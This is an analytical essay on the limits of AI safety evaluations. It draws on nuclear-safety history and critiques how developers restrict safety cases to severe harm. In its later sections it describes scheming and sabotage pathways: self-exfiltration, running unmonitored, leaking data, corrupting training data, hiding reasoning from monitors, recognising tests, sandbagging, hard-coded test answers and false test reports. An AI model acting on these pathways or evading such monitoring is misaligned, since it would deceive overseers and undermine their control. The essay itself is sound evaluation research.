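The inference from a part to the whole can be strictly valid. If a harmful task requires every one of k steps, then

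P(whole) ≤ the smallest of P(step 1), P(step 2), …, P(step k)

because the whole succeeds only when each step does. To corrupt every backup unnoticed, for example, the coding agent would have to find the backups, get write access and avoid the integrity checks. If it can find them only once in a thousand attempts, it can't complete the task more often than that, whatever its other skills. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* calls a test of this kind a bottleneck assessment. If experts think that laboratory skills are what stops novices from making biological weapons, the developer tests whether the model can supply those skills.

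The formula depends on the claim that the step is necessary, but an agent that can't find the backups might ask an employee where they are. The Frontier Model Forum warns that experts may identify the wrong bottleneck, that better tools may later get a model past it, and that two models with complementary strengths may succeed where each fails alone. Goemans and colleagues add that developers may be tempted to choose exercises their model does badly on, and that a model might underperform on purpose, though they considered this very unlikely for models in 2024. They leave new kinds of attack out of the proxy tests, because nobody can write an exercise for an attack nobody has thought of, and rely on monitoring after release instead.

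The argument is weaker when the easier task isn't part of the harder one and merely seems to need less of the same skill. It then depends on the tasks forming a cumulative scale, also called a Guttman scale after the sociologist Louis Guttman, who described it in the 1940s. On a perfect scale, anyone who passes a hard item also passes every easier one, so you can tell from the total score which items they passed. Four pass-or-fail items can produce sixteen patterns, but only five fit a perfect scale: no passes, the easiest alone, the two easiest, the three easiest, or all four.

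Real data rarely fit the predicted pattern perfectly, so researchers calculate a coefficient of reproducibility, which is one minus the share of answers that deviate from the pattern. Researchers commonly accept a scale if its coefficient is at least 0.90. That may be good enough for a survey of attitudes, but it allows up to one in ten predictions to be wrong, and an inability argument could depend on one of those wrong predictions.

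Language models that solve hard problems can still fail at easy ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared several families of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But even the larger and more heavily trained models, which solved many hard questions, had no range of easy questions on which they were reliably correct. They also gave plausible wrong answers more often than earlier models, which had tended to avoid the question.

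Later models are far more capable, but their abilities are still uneven. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Thinking* that a model could almost always solve a disc-moving puzzle that takes 31 moves, yet failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Fewer moves don't necessarily make a puzzle easier for a model, which is a problem for anyone choosing proxy tasks by how hard they look. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes the model as substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 and more accurate overall, but slightly more prone to making up facts.

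Given such results, success on hard work doesn't establish competence on easy work, since an agent that repairs a difficult bug may still misread a simple test log. An agent may also fail an easy exercise but manage a harder one, and anyone arguing that it lacks an ability has to rule that out. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that a model with a new ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate testing even if it scores lower than its predecessors on general benchmarks.

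### Why toxicologists start with mild effects

Toxicologists also use one effect to cover many, but they usually choose a mild one. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines the critical effect of a substance as the first adverse effect, or its known precursor, to appear in the most sensitive species as the dose rises. When it sets a reference dose, an estimate of the daily amount people can take in without appreciable risk, it assumes that preventing the critical effect prevents all other adverse effects.

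Suppose a chemical causes slight weight loss in rats at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, liver damage at 300 and death at 1,000, and the highest dose tested without any adverse effect is 50. Regulators would start from 50 and typically divide by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. The resulting limit of 0.5 is low enough to prevent the weight loss, so it should also prevent the liver damage and deaths.

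A limit based on the worst effect can fail to protect people from milder ones. In 1986, for example, the EPA set an enforceable limit of 4 milligrams of fluoride per litre of drinking water to prevent crippling skeletal fluorosis, a bone disease, and a non-binding limit of 2 milligrams to prevent discoloured teeth. The US National Research Council's *Fluoride in Drinking Water* (2006) later reported that about 10% of children in communities at or near the 4-milligram limit had severe tooth enamel damage.

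The toxicologists' rule works because the effects share a cause, the dose, and appear in a known order as the dose rises. The EPA doesn't rely on the rule for many carcinogens, because it assumes that any dose of them carries some risk and so there is no safe level at which to set a limit.

The coding agent has no obvious equivalent of a dose. Its autonomy might serve as one if wrong edits always became noticeable at a lower level of autonomy than database deletions did. The company could then increase autonomy gradually and stop at the first rise in wrong edits. But an agent can delete a database with one command, even if it has made no wrong edits before. Testing only for mild failures would therefore need evidence to justify it, just as testing only for severe ones does.

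### What a clean result supports

Whichever failure evaluators choose, a clean result from a small sample rules out very little, by the 3/n rule. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten papers on AI alignment for independent verification of their main claim and found none. The 95% interval for the share of papers with such verification still ran up to 27.8%, using a slightly different method from the 3/n rule. Likewise, an agent that completed ten database scenarios without deleting the database could still delete it in a quarter of similar scenarios.

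The runs also have to be independent. Anthropic says that its extreme scenarios for Haiku 4.5 were many similar variants of three core situations. If a model recognises one of those situations as a test, it will probably recognise most of its variants too, so thousands of runs may provide little more evidence than three. After three independent runs with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 63%.

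The limit also applies only to runs like those in the test. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can settle the failure probability of a general-purpose system, because the situations it might face are endless. A company with a narrow, stable workload can come closer to settling it by sampling from that workload, but the limit still covers only failures that someone looked for. If nobody compared the agent's reports with its logs, the agent could have completed 3,000 runs without a deletion and still made a false report in every one.

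### Scoring the same runs for several failures

The company may not need more runs to find the false reports, because it can score the runs it already has. Souly and colleagues designed their scenarios to detect sabotage, but they also counted refusals, a less serious problem, in the same transcripts. Anthropic scored 830 transcripts of Haiku 4.5 for misuse, deception of users, excessive praise, self-preservation and over a dozen other traits.

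If evaluators split 3,000 runs among ten failure modes and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that each failure occurs in fewer than about one in 100 runs. If they score every run for all ten instead, each limit falls to about one in 1,000. With ten separate limits, at least one is more likely to be wrong, but evaluators can correct for this by requiring 99.5% confidence in each. Each limit is then about 5.3 divided by the number of runs, or one in 570, which is still far better than one in 100. A run with none of the ten failures also counts as one clean run for the whole group, so after 3,000 such runs, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 runs contain any of the ten.

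A run counts towards a limit only if the failure could have occurred in it. Anthropic cautions that many of the behaviours it scored could realistically occur in only some of the 830 transcripts, so the absolute scores, which were averaged over all of them, generally meant little. In the company's scenario, the agent might stop at the credential mismatch in 2,400 of the 3,000 runs and go on to test its code and report the results in only 600. If all 600 reports were accurate, the limit for false reports would be 3/600, or one in 200. If 60 were false, the rate would be 10%, but averaging over all 3,000 runs would give 2%.

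The test conditions also have to suit the milder failure. An agent under a severe deadline may misreport its test results more often than it would in ordinary work, and one that suspects it is being evaluated may report them more carefully. The company could make its scenario more useful by giving the agent a real bug to fix and a test suite that takes twenty minutes to run, and requiring it to report the results before it reaches the credential mismatch.

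## What Three Mile Island showed about planning for the worst accident

In the 1960s and 1970s, American regulators planned for reactor accidents around a bounding case, the sudden break of the largest pipe carrying cooling water. On March 28, 1979, a much smaller leak through a single stuck valve wrecked a reactor core at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The emergency pumps could have replaced the lost water several times over, but the operators had reduced their flow.

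### The largest pipe

A reactor's uranium fuel heats water by fission, the splitting of atoms. Control rods can stop fission almost at once, but the radioactive material left in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 7% of the earlier output. If the cooling water drains away, this heat is enough to melt the fuel. Walker (2004) explains in *Three Mile Island*, a history of the accident, that experts worried most about a large pipe rupturing, because the core could then overheat within seconds.

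Regulators at first expected the containment building, a massive shell of steel and concrete, to hold the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. In 1967 a committee warned the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, that in newer and larger plants molten fuel might break out of the containment building if the emergency cooling failed. Public safety now depended heavily on the emergency cooling, which did badly in early tests. When researchers drained a model reactor through a break, about 90% of the emergency water ran out the same way. The model's core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real reactor.

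The Atomic Energy Commission held 125 days of hearings on the problem and in December 1973 issued a final rule that was meant to be conservative. The calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel could not exceed 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, down from 2,300 in an interim version. The interim version had also required designers to assume that no emergency water would reach the core during the first rush of coolant out of the reactor.

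A plant that could cope with all this could presumably cope with a small leak. This is the safeguard form of the bounding argument described earlier, and a good deal of analysis supported the safeguard. The argument was also correct about the quantity of water.

### How a small leak uncovered the core

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission, 1979) reconstructed the accident almost second by second. At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The steam generators normally carried heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's own cooling water grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to relieve the pressure, as designed, and after eight seconds the control rods dropped and ended fission.

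The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping. A light in the control room showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. The plant had no direct indicator of the valve's position.

After about two minutes, the pressure had fallen so far that the emergency pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. But the operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's coolant. They had been trained never to let the system fill completely, since that would make the pressure hard to control and might damage equipment. About two and a half minutes after the pumps came on, an operator shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

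The water level in the pressuriser was misleading. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressuriser, so the level rose even as the reactor emptied. The operators thought they had too much water and started draining some off.

In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its coolant. That averages 320 gallons a minute, including the water the operators drained on purpose. At full flow, the emergency pumps could have supplied water about three times as fast.

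There were other signs of a leak. The pipe below the valve reached 285 degrees, and one emergency procedure listed 200 degrees as the sign of an open valve. But the pipe usually ran hot because of a slight leak, so the crew discounted the reading. Water collected in the bottom of the containment building. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Shortly after 5 a.m. the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators followed their training and switched them off to protect them, which ended the forced flow of water through the core.

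Someone closed a backup valve at 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the leak began. By 6:48 as much as two thirds of the 12-foot core may have been out of the water, and the emergency pumps did not cover it again until about 10:30. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Commission Findings*, the tubes failed on about 90% of the fuel rods, and parts of the core may have exceeded 4,000 degrees. The Commission concluded that if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

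Very little radioactivity reached the public. One projection put the expected number of resulting cancers at 0.7 among the roughly two million people within 50 miles. The accident was still expensive, at an estimated $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the plant and more if they couldn't. Planning for a severe accident had protected the neighbours fairly well, because the containment building held in most of the radioactivity, but it did not keep a smaller failure from ruining the reactor.

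### Why the protection didn't carry over

According to the Kemeny Commission, regulators and industry had naturally asked what the worst equipment failure would be. They studied large breaks thoroughly and came to believe that they "need not worry about the analysis of 'less important' accidents" if plants could control the large breaks.

After a large break, automatic equipment has to do nearly everything because people are too slow, so analysts could leave operators out without losing much. A small leak develops over minutes or hours, which gives operators time to recognise and deal with it, but also to misunderstand it and switch off equipment they need. Both accidents require the same emergency pumps, but safety in a small leak also depends on operators knowing when to leave the pumps running, which analysing a large break does not establish.

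Leaving operators out of an accident analysis is conservative only if they never make an accident worse. Roger Mattson, a director at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told the Kemeny Commission that people had thought of the operator as "a force for good", so ignoring operators seemed conservative because it left out help they would probably give. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the emergency pumps fail on their own once in every 1,000 times they are needed, and that operators wrongly shut them down in one small leak out of 20. After a large break, when operators have no time to intervene, the pumps fail 0.1% of the time. After a small leak, they fail or are shut down about 5% of the time, which is about fifty times as often.

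The company with the coding agent could make the same mistake with its backups. From a successful recovery drill, it would learn a lot about recovering from a deleted database, which everyone notices, but almost nothing about whether an employee would spot slow data corruption in time.

The control room had a similar weakness. It displayed the coolant's temperature and pressure but did not directly warn operators that the combination meant boiling. The Kemeny Commission thought such design gaps were perhaps due to a focus on large breaks, where operators have little to do. The Commission was right to be tentative, because poor training and confusing procedures also contributed to the accident, and a regulator could neglect both for reasons unrelated to large breaks.

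Emergency planning relied on a severe case too. To decide how large an area around a plant needed protective measures, the owner calculated the radiation released in a very serious hypothetical accident and marked out the zone where a person would receive at least 25,000 millirems. Because this threshold was so high, the zone at Three Mile Island extended only two miles. During the real accident, which was far less serious than the hypothetical one, the NRC considered evacuating people up to 20 miles away. The plan had paired a severe accident with a high threshold for harm, so it left out people who might receive smaller doses. The Kemeny Commission recommended planning for a range of accidents instead, particularly smaller and more likely ones.

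A lesser failure can also disable the protection against a greater one. In 1975, according to Walker, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks when the flame set fire to foam around some electrical cables. The fire burned about 2,000 cables and disabled all the emergency core cooling in one reactor, though other systems kept the core covered with water. Analyzing how the emergency cooling would respond to a broken pipe would not have helped predict that a cable fire could disable it.

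### What analysts already knew

Thomas Pigford, a professor of nuclear engineering who sat on the Kemeny Commission, generally agreed with its report but disputed part of its account of small breaks. He wrote in his *Supplemental View* that an accident of this type "was known and had been analyzed and predicted." He accepted that small breaks needed more emphasis. He also thought the equipment had performed well and that operators' ability to defeat it had received too little attention.

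His best evidence is probably the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400. It took three years and cost about $4 million. The NRC describes it as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are and what their consequences would be. The analysts worked through many sequences of failures, including loss of coolant and lesser disturbances that require a shutdown, instead of starting with one accident and assuming the rest were milder.

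The Kemeny Commission reported that, according to this study, small breaks like the one at Three Mile Island were much more likely than the large break used for design and could have the same consequences. If both can melt the core, the size of the break is a poor guide to how severe the accident will be.

The Commission said that, based on the study's figures, an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within the about 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run. An accident that happens on average once every 400 reactor-years has a 63% chance of happening at least once in that time.

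So Pigford was right that analysts had foreseen this kind of accident. But the NRC had not used the study systematically when reviewing plant designs, and its licensing reviews still concentrated on large breaks. Although analysts still studied small breaks, the bounding argument had made it easier for the NRC to do without the results.

Pigford and the rest of the Commission also disagreed about hydrogen. During licensing, the plant's owner and the NRC had agreed that after a large break, hydrogen would not reach a significant concentration in the containment building for weeks. In the accident, hot metal reacted with steam and within ten hours produced enough hydrogen to cause a burn or explosion that raised the pressure in the building by 28 pounds per square inch. The Commission saw this as an effect of a smaller accident that had been missed because of the emphasis on large breaks. Pigford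 replied that analysis of a break of any size predicts a great deal of hydrogen if someone cuts the emergency water as much as the operators did.

His objection seems sound as physics, and it means the small hole didn't itself make the hydrogen problem worse. But an analyst working on large breaks would have had little reason to think operators would cut the water, while one working on small breaks could have pointed to a case where they had.

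In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps. They closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and since the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, nothing serious followed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised related concerns. None of these concerns reached the operators at Three Mile Island, so more analysis of small breaks might not have prevented the accident unless somebody had also turned it into a clear instruction to leave the pumps on.

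The industry's good record had made such warnings easier to ignore. The Kemeny Commission found that after years without evidence of harm to the public, the belief that the plants were safe enough had grown into a conviction. This is the absence form of the bounding argument, and the record could not support it. In his supplementary statement, Pigford cited 480 reactor-years with no identifiable effect on public health. By the 3/n rule, that excludes only harmful accident rates above about one in 160 reactor-years. With the 72 reactors then operating, the record was compatible with a harmful accident somewhere in the country about every two years.

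Afterwards, *Commission Recommendations* called for continuing studies of small breaks and of accidents with several failures at once, with particular attention to human error.

### Limiting cases in current engineering

Nuclear engineers still use bounding cases, which they call limiting cases, but they choose them within much narrower groups of events. Under NRC guidance, licence applicants group events by type and expected frequency, so that only the limiting cases in each group need quantitative analysis. This saves a lot of work, which is also why AI evaluators would like to skip milder tests.

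The detailed rules are in the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2007), which the agency's reviewers use to assess applications, and in a 2023 draft revision. The NRC first issued this part of the plan in 1975, before the accident, so some of its rules may not have come from the accident. Reviewers check that the applicant has considered a broad enough range of events, and the 2023 draft calls for a systematic search based on the particular plant and site. These checks support the premise that no event in the class is worse than the limiting case.

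The plan sorts events into seven types by their effect on the plant. Losing coolant is one type, and losing the ability to remove heat is another. Events of the same type tend to place similar demands on the safety systems, so the grouping helps support the premise that a safeguard for one event also works for another.

Comparing events of the same type can be simple. If two events differ only in how fast a valve closes, the faster closure may well produce the higher pressure, and an engineer can treat it as limiting with a short explanation. The NRC requires more scrutiny and justification when an applicant claims that an event of one type bounds an accident of another. For the coding agent, deleting one table and deleting the whole database might belong to the same type, but a false test report would belong to a different one.

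Even a single event may need more than one limiting case. When a turbine shuts down unexpectedly, one set of starting conditions gives the highest pressure in the cooling system and a different set brings the fuel closest to overheating. Engineers analyse both because an acceptable pressure doesn't show that the fuel will stay cool enough. Ranking the cases on one measure at a time preserves the premise that harms can be ranked, but it leaves engineers with several worst cases instead of one.

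The NRC also sets stricter limits for frequent events than for rare ones. The tubes around the fuel have to survive any event that engineers expect at least once in a plant's life, such as a minor coolant leak or the accidental opening of a relief valve. After a rare accident, such as the rupture of the largest pipe, some fuel damage may be acceptable if the core can still be cooled. A plant could therefore pass its analysis of a large pipe break with a result that would fail the test for a minor leak.

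The NRC explains these limits by saying that risk, meaning expected harm, should be about the same for every event. If designers achieved this for 20 events, the worst accident would account for only a twentieth of the total risk. This is an argument against concentrating on the worst accident, even in an industry where it would be very bad.

Another rule is that an event engineers expect during a plant's life must not turn into a serious accident unless other, independent faults occur. This keeps them from classifying an event as mild when it could become severe on its own. But the exception for independent faults is large. Three Mile Island began with an ordinary loss of feedwater and became serious after a valve stuck and the operators cut back the pumps.

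Other rules improve the analysis itself. Applicants must assume the most damaging single failure in each safety system they rely on, and reviewers check that they have considered operator errors. The 2023 draft would also require certain advanced reactors to reach a safe condition and stay there for at least 72 hours without operator action. Operators would then not need to diagnose a slow accident correctly, but they could still make the plant unsafe by doing the wrong thing.

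### Frequencies, likelier outcomes and combined goals

In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts also group similar starting events so that they can model each group once. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes that the choice of starting events can greatly influence the model. Analysts usually give each group the consequences of its most demanding member and the combined frequency of all its members. If ten valves and joints could each leak once in 10,000 years, the group has a leak about once in 1,000 years. An analyst who kept only the frequency of the worst leak would understate the total tenfold. Adding the frequencies preserves the premise that the whole class has a known limit, and their sum is the F in the F × H bound.

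When a hazard can end in several ways, aviation safety analysts normally start from the worst credible outcome. Under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, they should also consider less severe outcomes, because a likelier one may carry more risk. Similarly, the coding agent's false test reports could do more total harm than a lost database. The guidance also supports the premise about frequency when one cause has both mild and severe effects.

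Car makers have a rule that resembles the safeguard form more closely. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers set a safety goal for each hazard and give it an integrity level from A to D, where D demands the most rigorous development. They may combine similar goals, but the combined goal must take the highest of their levels. If one braking fault calls for level B and a similar one for level D, the goal that covers both gets level D.

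This protects the premise that the safeguard carries over by ensuring that the worse hazard doesn't get the weaker protection. It is a sensible use of a bounding case because the engineers are building one function to prevent both faults, so the extra rigour benefits both. But it only works when the goals are already similar, and preventing a deletion has little in common with preventing a false report.

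## How AI developers limit their safety arguments to severe harm

AI developers mostly don't use severe cases to cover milder ones, which nuclear engineers and car makers do only when the events are alike. When AI developers publish arguments about catastrophic risk, they usually exclude milder harm or give it lower priority. They claim only that evidence about some routes to catastrophe covers others, or that evidence about one model covers a similar one. A company choosing a coding agent can learn a good deal about sabotage from these documents, but very little about false test reports.

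### Which harms count as severe

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the five criteria OpenAI sets for the risks it tracks in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI must be able to identify a plausible route from AI to the harm and to measure the capability involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way or on the same scale with the tools of 2021. Its effects must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

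A false test report doesn't meet most of these criteria. People misreported tests long before AI, a single report rarely does much damage, and someone can usually correct it. OpenAI uses the criteria to decide which risks deserve its closest attention, and it doesn't claim that good results on those risks are evidence about the others.

The list would also be a poor bounding case for AI harm in general. The worst harm may not be on it, because a severe risk can fail the second criterion if nobody knows how to measure it yet. The framework also scores 0% for open-ended red teaming in the assessment, because it describes no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before a release.

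Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines severe harm as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It leaves the exact threshold to society, but treats the permanent destruction of humanity as clearly severe and excludes any harm that happens regularly. A self-driving car crash doesn't count, for instance, because cars with human drivers regularly have fatal crashes.

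They separate the two kinds of harm because each needs a different method. For most risks they favour "observe and mitigate", in which a developer releases a technology in stages, looks for problems through monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties, and tightens its safeguards once it knows what goes wrong. Precautions taken too early can sacrifice benefits without reducing harm. But developers can't wait for a catastrophe to happen before guarding against it. When scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, they had to rule it out by calculation.

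Shah and colleagues therefore limit their scope, but they say the risks outside it are important too. Their rule excluding harms that occur regularly is awkward because it makes severity depend on frequency. Taken literally, the rule means that a cyberattack costing billions would stop being severe once such attacks became routine. They probably mean to exclude only harms that society already knows how to live with.

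Observing first also requires somebody to notice the harm, and users, as noted earlier, are poor testers.

DeepMind also leaves out mistakes, where an AI system causes harm without knowing that it will. For example, a system that runs a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Many of a coding agent's wrong edits would be mistakes in this sense. Shah and colleagues think severe harm from mistakes is much less likely than severe harm from misuse or from a model that knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards against a mistake, so ordinary safety engineering, including testing, should work about as well as it does for human error.

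This is a judgement about priority, and it assumes somebody does the ordinary testing. A developer couldn't cite it as a reason to skip tests for wrong edits. The paper also concedes that severe harm from human mistakes is rare partly because the bar for "severe" is so high.

### DeepMind's inability argument

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind argued that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. The argument has two premises:

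1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals are. DeepMind therefore doesn't have to show that the model is well-intentioned, which would be much harder. This is the bottleneck reasoning described earlier, but with two bottlenecks. DeepMind supports the first premise with published research and its own analysis of how harm might happen, and the second with results from proxy tasks.

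The first premise is plausible only for severe harm. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight of employees has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Lesser harm doesn't require that skill. Employees with no talent for concealment often break software, and a coding agent can file a false test report without any plan to deceive. The premise becomes less plausible as the threshold for harm falls, so the lower severity of false reports isn't enough to extend the argument to them, and DeepMind doesn't try to do so.

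Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined DeepMind's argument using methods from safety-critical industries. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but objected that the company never defined severe harm or justified leaving out less severe harm.

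The reviewers knew that DeepMind had elsewhere left it to society to define severe harm. They replied that, until society agrees on a definition, DeepMind has to state what scale of harm its argument covers, because outsiders can't review a claim about an undefined property. They then defined severe harm themselves as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. OpenAI's financial threshold is more than a hundred times higher, so a $10 billion loss would meet the reviewers' threshold but not OpenAI's.

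The first premise is hard to test because DeepMind didn't give a threshold for severe harm. The reviewers offered two counterexamples, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and the Knight Capital trading failure of 2012. In each, a single faulty update did great damage without any stealth. But Knight Capital lost about $460 million, less than half the reviewers' own threshold, so whether it counts against DeepMind depends on where DeepMind would set the threshold.

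How much it matters that a safety argument leaves out milder harm depends on the argument's purpose. Researchers can reasonably choose a narrow question, but a company deciding whether to deploy a model needs someone to have considered the other risks too. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether the argument they reviewed was meant as research or as support for a deployment decision. DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public summary of the model and its testing, but later described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers recommend establishing what share of the total risk a safety case is meant to cover and how it fits with any other safety cases.

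Even within the argument's scope, they judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model performs poorly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. The main claim in DeepMind's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is also broader than the text because it doesn't mention scheming. Someone who read only the diagram might think the argument also covered misuse and honest mistakes.

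DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review contains no reply from DeepMind to the objection about milder harm. The closest reply is the earlier argument for "observe and mitigate", which gives a reason to treat milder harms differently. For that argument to answer the objection fully, DeepMind would also have to show that it was monitoring Gemini for those harms.

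### Anthropic's nine pathways

Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerns Claude Opus 4, defines sabotage risk as the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excludes sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hard-coding answers to tests (writing code that returns what a test expects without solving the underlying problem). For a software company, hard-coding answers closely resembles a false test report.

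One of Anthropic's later findings shows what such a scope can leave out. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic briefly checked how it treated users who appeared to have serious delusions. The results were largely encouraging because the model tended to push back gently. A larger investigation after release found that the model became less reliable and began to affirm the delusion if the simulated user kept insisting. Anthropic called this its most concerning new finding since the release and took steps to reduce the behaviour, but said it wasn't relevant to sabotage.

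A model can pose little risk of sabotage and still harm a vulnerable person. It took a separate test with longer conversations to discover how serious this problem was.

Anthropic excluded hard-coded answers from the harms in scope, but used tests for them to help judge the more serious risk of sabotage. It was concerned that a model rewarded for cheating on tests might learn to deceive people more generally. It found narrow cheating in Opus 4 but no sign that this had spread into wider deception.

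Anthropic then assessed nine pathways by which sabotage might lead to a catastrophe. Each is an intermediate step, such as corrupted safety research, that could make a catastrophe more likely later. Anthropic calls the nine "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance against catastrophic risk as a whole. This claim extends to other routes to catastrophe but not to milder harms.

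For each pathway, Anthropic rated how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex the hardest single action would be. It also rated how much reassurance it got from safeguards such as monitoring and from the model's apparent lack of a tendency to misbehave in this way.

| Pathway | Frequency needed | Complexity | Reassurance from the model's tendencies | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
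| Doing safety research badly on purpose, many times | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety projects | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting security holes for later models | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Leaking the developer's confidential information | Low | Low | Moderate | Weak |
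| Copying itself to an outside server | Low | High | Moderate | Strong |
| Running unmonitored on the developer's own systems | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Skewing decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |

The ratings for frequency and complexity don't measure how bad a pathway is or how likely it is. They help show which evidence is relevant to it. Anthropic makes three general claims about Opus 4:

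1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
2. It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

The first two claims are reasons to doubt a pathway that requires a complex action. The third is a reason to doubt one that requires frequent misbehaviour in unrelated sessions, because the model would need a lasting goal to keep misbehaving.

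Frequent misbehaviour also gives people more chances to notice. Suppose, hypothetically, that monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each harmful act, independently of the others. It then has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of a hundred such acts, but only a 5% chance of catching an act that happens once. Anthropic accordingly says it has strong reassurance against harm that requires long, reliable execution and less against harm from one-off actions.

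Leaking confidential information is the only pathway rated low on both frequency and complexity. A model that already has access to internal documents needs little skill to disclose them, and a few leaks could do outsized damage. Anthropic ran a small test in which the model worked as a coding assistant and came across evidence of severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer. The model leaked nothing in 11 scenarios, each run 10 times.

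By the 3/n rule, 110 runs without a leak give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 2.7% on the leak rate in such scenarios. If the ten runs of each scenario are so alike that they count as one, the limit rises to about 24%. Anthropic says its methods are far from decisively ruling out rare behaviour that can happen within a single conversation.

Anthropic considered leaks the least well-mitigated pathway and the one most likely to lead to a significant incident, but also the furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm. An evaluator choosing a single bounding case would have picked leaks if they went by likelihood, but not if they went by severity. Anthropic instead assessed all nine pathways, and said it had no confident ranking of them by expected harm.

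A false test report is more like a leak than an elaborate plot, since it takes one action and little skill. It doesn't even require a dangerous goal. If a company tried to extend Anthropic's argument to false reports, the three general claims would provide almost no support, and the company would have to rely on monitoring designed to catch something else.

### METR's objections and the 2026 report

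METR examined the pilot at Anthropic's invitation. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was very low, and that low risk on all nine pathways indicated low sabotage risk overall. It saw three significant problems but didn't think any of them changed the conclusion.

METR objected that Anthropic hadn't explained its complexity ratings, mainly those for sabotaging safety research and corrupting training data. The difficulty of both depends heavily on the developer's precautions, so the ratings partly reflect Anthropic's safeguards. METR wrote that without any precautions, sabotage could conceivably be within reach of current systems. If a pathway turned out to be simpler than Anthropic thought, evidence that the model is weak at complex tasks would do little to rule that pathway out.

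The other two problems came from the claim that Opus 4 can't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR pointed out that this doesn't cover simple reasoning. A model might act on a misaligned tendency almost by instinct, with little sign of it in the written reasoning that monitors read. It might also recognise a test without writing that down, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests less reliable than they seemed. METR thought both unlikely to create significant sabotage risk, given the experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. But relying on evidence from complex tasks would be a bigger problem for anyone trying to apply it to everyday failures.

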